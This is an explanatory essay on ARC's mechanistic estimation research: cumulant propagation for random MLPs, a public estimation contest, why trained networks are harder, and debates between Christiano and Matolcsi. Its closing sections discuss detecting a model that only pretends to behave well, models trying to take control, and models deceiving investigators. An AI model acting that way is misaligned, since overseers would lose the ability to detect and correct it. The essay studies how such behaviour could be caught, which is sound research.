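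Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested cumulant propagation on networks with n neurons in every layer. They drew each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. Their algorithm takes the weights of one network and estimates its average output over normally distributed inputs without running the network. They measured the algorithm's squared error, averaged over many random networks.

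When the weights are random, different neurons are only weakly correlated, with a covariance typically of order 1/√n in a network of width n. Leaving out all cumulants above order K then gives a mean squared error of order 1/n^K. Tracking covariances (K = 2) takes about as much computation as running the network on n inputs, while sampling would need about n² inputs to be equally accurate. At width 256, ignoring constants, tracking covariances therefore gives the accuracy of 65,536 samples with the computation needed for 256.

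The best version of the algorithm stores the higher cumulants in a compressed form. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a network of width n, it reaches a mean squared error of ε² in time of order n/ε², while sampling takes time of order n²/ε². The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, and a target ε² of order 1/n² or smaller.

The algorithm approximates the activation function's effect on each covariance, which works for two different neurons because their covariance is small. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which does not shrink as the network gets wider, so the algorithm must calculate such terms more exactly. When Wu and colleagues removed this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling as the network got wider.

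They also tested ReLU networks, which the theorem does not cover. They computed the true averages from about 17 billion samples per network. At width 256 with four hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the algorithms beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases were more than 100 times as efficient. With two hidden layers, the algorithms were around 1,000 times as efficient, but with eight, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling.

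To test rare events, Wu and colleagues estimated how often a value in the last layer exceeds 3. Their third-order algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples, and that many samples can barely detect a probability of one in 5,695. For probabilities 100 times smaller than that, the algorithm's relative error was still below 30 per cent. It beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller, or about one in 57 million.

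These results are impressive, but the rare events in the tests came from ordinary variation in random networks, and nobody had trained the networks to react to a special input. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) also reports that although the algorithms use fewer arithmetic operations than sampling, they often take longer to run because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

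### Deeper networks

Wu and colleagues conjecture that with L hidden layers of width n, the error relative to sampling noise is at most a constant times (L/n)^K. For K = 3, going from four layers to 32 at the same width would then make this bound 512 times larger. The width would have to grow with the depth to prevent this.

ARC turned the problem into a public contest in May 2026 and acknowledged that its methods break down as networks get deeper. Contestants could use any method, including sampling. The first full phase used networks of width 256 with 32 layers.

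*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), by the contestant jamesrahenry, surveys the published entries. Tracking third-order cumulants improved accuracy 46-fold at four layers, but the gain fell to 1.3-fold at 32 layers, where the method also became unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory. The best published entries used improved forms of sampling, and several teams used propagated estimates only to reduce the random error in their samples.

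According to the survey, errors in the means pass from layer to layer without fading, so they build up. Neurons near the ReLU threshold also tend to switch together, and this tendency grows with depth. Correlations between neurons can therefore make estimates inaccurate even when every weight is independent.

The survey covers only published methods, and the contestants with the best scores had published nothing. Their scores were also preliminary. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, based the prizes on a second phase ending on 19 September, with new networks for the final test.

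### Why training makes the problem harder

A trained network is much harder to estimate than a random one. ARC explains that its algorithms start from a normal approximation and track the simplest departures from it, but training can make particular high-order departures important. For example, a network could learn to combine ten internal signals whose product is always 1. An algorithm that stops at fourth order would treat those signals as independent.

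Even training a single layer causes this problem. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *ARC progress update*, studied networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the weights after that layer are trained. They do not expect cumulant propagation to work there, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. They plan to give the estimator extra tables of numbers describing the function the network computes. They can construct these tables if the hidden layer is wide enough, but the answer is then an infinite sum. They had only partly worked out how to approximate that sum efficiently.

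ARC has two related proposals for trained networks in general. The first is to give the estimator advice about which correlations to track, and to update that advice after each training step. For the ten signals, the advice could be as short as "the product of these ten is always 1".

The second is to find a more structured random distribution from which the trained weights would be a typical draw. Wu and colleagues compare this with Terence Tao's division of mathematical objects into a structured part and a random part, which he has applied to the primes. The structured distribution would also be a compressed description of the weights. ARC does not think this works as it stands. A network might begin by scrambling its weights with a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and the structure that matters might appear only in the function's output.

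Both proposals involve following the network through training. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, explains why in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). Most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights were that obscure, studying the finished network would be hopeless, but someone who had watched its structure form could still describe that structure.

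Winer admits that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice. He says that good toy examples would be a huge success and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's goal is to match sampling in every case, in the belief that an estimator which does so will beat it wherever a network has a lot of structure. Neyman and colleagues call this belief the matching sampling principle. For every type of network, there should be an estimator that takes the weights and an explanation no longer than the weights. For every setting of the weights, some explanation should make the estimator meet three conditions at any chosen accuracy ε:

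- It takes no longer than running the network on about 1/ε² random inputs.
- Its squared error is no larger than sampling would give with that many inputs.
- It is mechanistic, meaning that it reasons from the structure of the network.

So far, nothing prevents the explanation from just containing the answer. In the full version, the estimator must therefore answer many questions about the same network and match sampling on average over a randomly chosen question.

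Suppose that only the first ten bits of a circuit's input affect its output, and that the circuit outputs 1 for 49 per cent of the 1,024 combinations of those bits. That is about ten combinations fewer than half, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanation only needs to list the bits that matter. The estimator can then check the 1,024 combinations itself, or as many as time allows, and assume that the circuit outputs 1 for half of the rest.

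"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. Winer's rule, which deductive estimators follow, is never to assume that unchecked cases resemble checked ones. He applies it to the average of the Liouville function over the numbers up to 2^30. A mechanistic estimator that treats the signs as independent would count every unchecked value there as 0.

Winer says the independence of these signs is unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. This is wrong, because the hypothesis only limits how large their total can be, and the signs cannot be independent, since λ(2n) is always −λ(n). The mistake doesn't undermine his broader point. He expects some estimates of this kind to fail, and claims that whenever one does, there is an argument that would correct it if supplied as advice.

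The principle is unproved. ARC has found suitable estimators for several random problems, including wide random networks and the share of a sphere that lies on the right side of many randomly placed planes. Wu and colleagues list very deep networks, narrow networks at high accuracy and trained networks as open problems.

In practice, someone must also be able to find the explanation. A second version of the principle therefore requires a program that builds the explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training itself. Neyman and colleagues do not require the estimator to check the explanation. They argue that a program that tracks training can report that the weights are unusual, even if it cannot give a short proof. This avoids opponents choosing misleading arguments for a heuristic estimator, but only if the program that builds the explanation is reliable.

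### How far does the comparison with primes go?

ARC's researchers make part of this comparison. Winer uses the usual argument for infinitely many twin primes as an example of a flawed but useful estimate. Christiano's examples of computational experiments that people have learned to predict include counting how many random numbers are prime. He argues that a trained network differs from such systems only in being far more complex.

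We can extend this comparison using Maier's theorem. Selberg's theorem covers almost all intervals, which leaves room for the exceptions Maier found. Similarly, the guarantee for random networks bounds only the average squared error over all the networks one might draw. It allows large errors for a few unusual networks, and trained networks are extremely unusual compared with random draws.

Assuming a strong form of the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture, Jha shows that a model based on independence can predict typical gaps between primes well but greatly underestimate the number of very long ones, where small primes act together. An estimator that is accurate for a network's ordinary behaviour might similarly miss the rare situations in which several parts of the network act together.

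Neyman and colleagues' example shows how large the error could be. A network causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. If they are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10^(−18), and we could estimate it from roughly a million samples instead of 10^18. But suppose any two of the conditions are independent and the third always holds when the first two do. The true probability is then 10^(−12), a million times higher, and checking the conditions in pairs would not reveal the mistake.

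Trained networks pose a further danger because, unlike the primes, they are the product of selection. Training keeps changing a network until it scores well, and even crude selection can make an estimator designed for random networks fail. If we drew a billion random networks and kept the one with the most extreme average output, that output would be about six standard deviations from its usual value, and training is a far more powerful search than this.

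Maier could also reason from the definition of a prime, but a large network has no comparable definition that explains what its weights do. Some networks' weights do follow from a short description. Winer points out that the rules of a few board games, a training program and a random seed would determine every weight of AlphaZero, a game-playing system. However, getting the weights from that description would require repeating the training.

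On the other hand, researchers can record every step of a network's training, and no such record exists for the primes. If the advice can follow training step by step, ARC may be able to notice a link as it forms.

### Christiano's case and the objections

Paul Christiano returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing ways of keeping AI systems under control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He sees ARC's approach as the most promising single backup.

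The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. Mathematicians discovered and explained thousands of patterns by hand. Training now discovers much more complicated patterns automatically, so he hopes a similar automatic search can find their explanations. He puts the chance of this at "less than 50-50".

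The history of the primes gives mixed support to the second bet. Number theorists explained Chebyshev's bias and the frequency of twin primes, but if Pintz is right, they missed Maier's irregularities for decades after they had the tools to find them. An automatic search might be more thorough, but it would need a test for whether it had missed something.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. In a reply to a comment, he says that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks. Explaining the models in AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks, would be "a huge milestone".

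David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, is more pessimistic. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he reports that ARC usually gave its ambitious plans a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success, and says his own figure would be much lower. He doubts that every surprising mathematical fact has a fairly short explanation. He also finds the idea of a formal language for all heuristic arguments daunting, since nobody has created anything like one.

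Matolcsi's biggest worry concerns facts that a network learns from data. A language model that reads "Barack" will usually continue with "Obama", and no analysis of its weights can explain why. An estimator has to accept this as a fact about the world. But if it may also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" in the same way, it will never detect a model that is only pretending to behave well. Matolcsi did not see how ARC could separate the facts an estimator should accept from those it should not.

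He also worried that a program searching for the best explanation could waste effort on connections that the model doesn't make. For example, a model might encode that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without linking the two facts. The program could then run out of computing power rediscovering gravity before it reached anything related to deception.

Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's position had changed. It now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, and to accept unexplained facts only about data from outside the system. For example, an estimator should be able to work out how much a chess program's chance of winning falls when it loses its queen, more accurately than by playing out games. The explanation would cover the structure the network has learned, and the estimator would handle unstructured details by using more computation. ARC would therefore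 no longer have to decide in advance which behaviours need explaining.

When the data comes from outside, Christiano would prefer the simplest facts that account for the network's performance. It is a simple fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", while the claim that the model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. This is reasonable in principle, but it relies on a measure of simplicity that ARC has not yet tested on a trained network. Another ARC researcher had already conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic use of the method can avoid the problem, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

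A commenter on Christiano's post raised a different objection, that even a perfect account of a network's calculations would not settle which of its actions people should count as harmful. Christiano's answer is to estimate the probability of a consequence, such as something looking badly wrong if people investigated an incident. That estimate should rise sharply if the model starts trying to take control. He accepts that this would fail if the model could also deceive the investigators, and that ARC's ideas for that case are incomplete.

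Christiano considers it an advantage that the new plan makes claims specific enough to fail. If it does fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.
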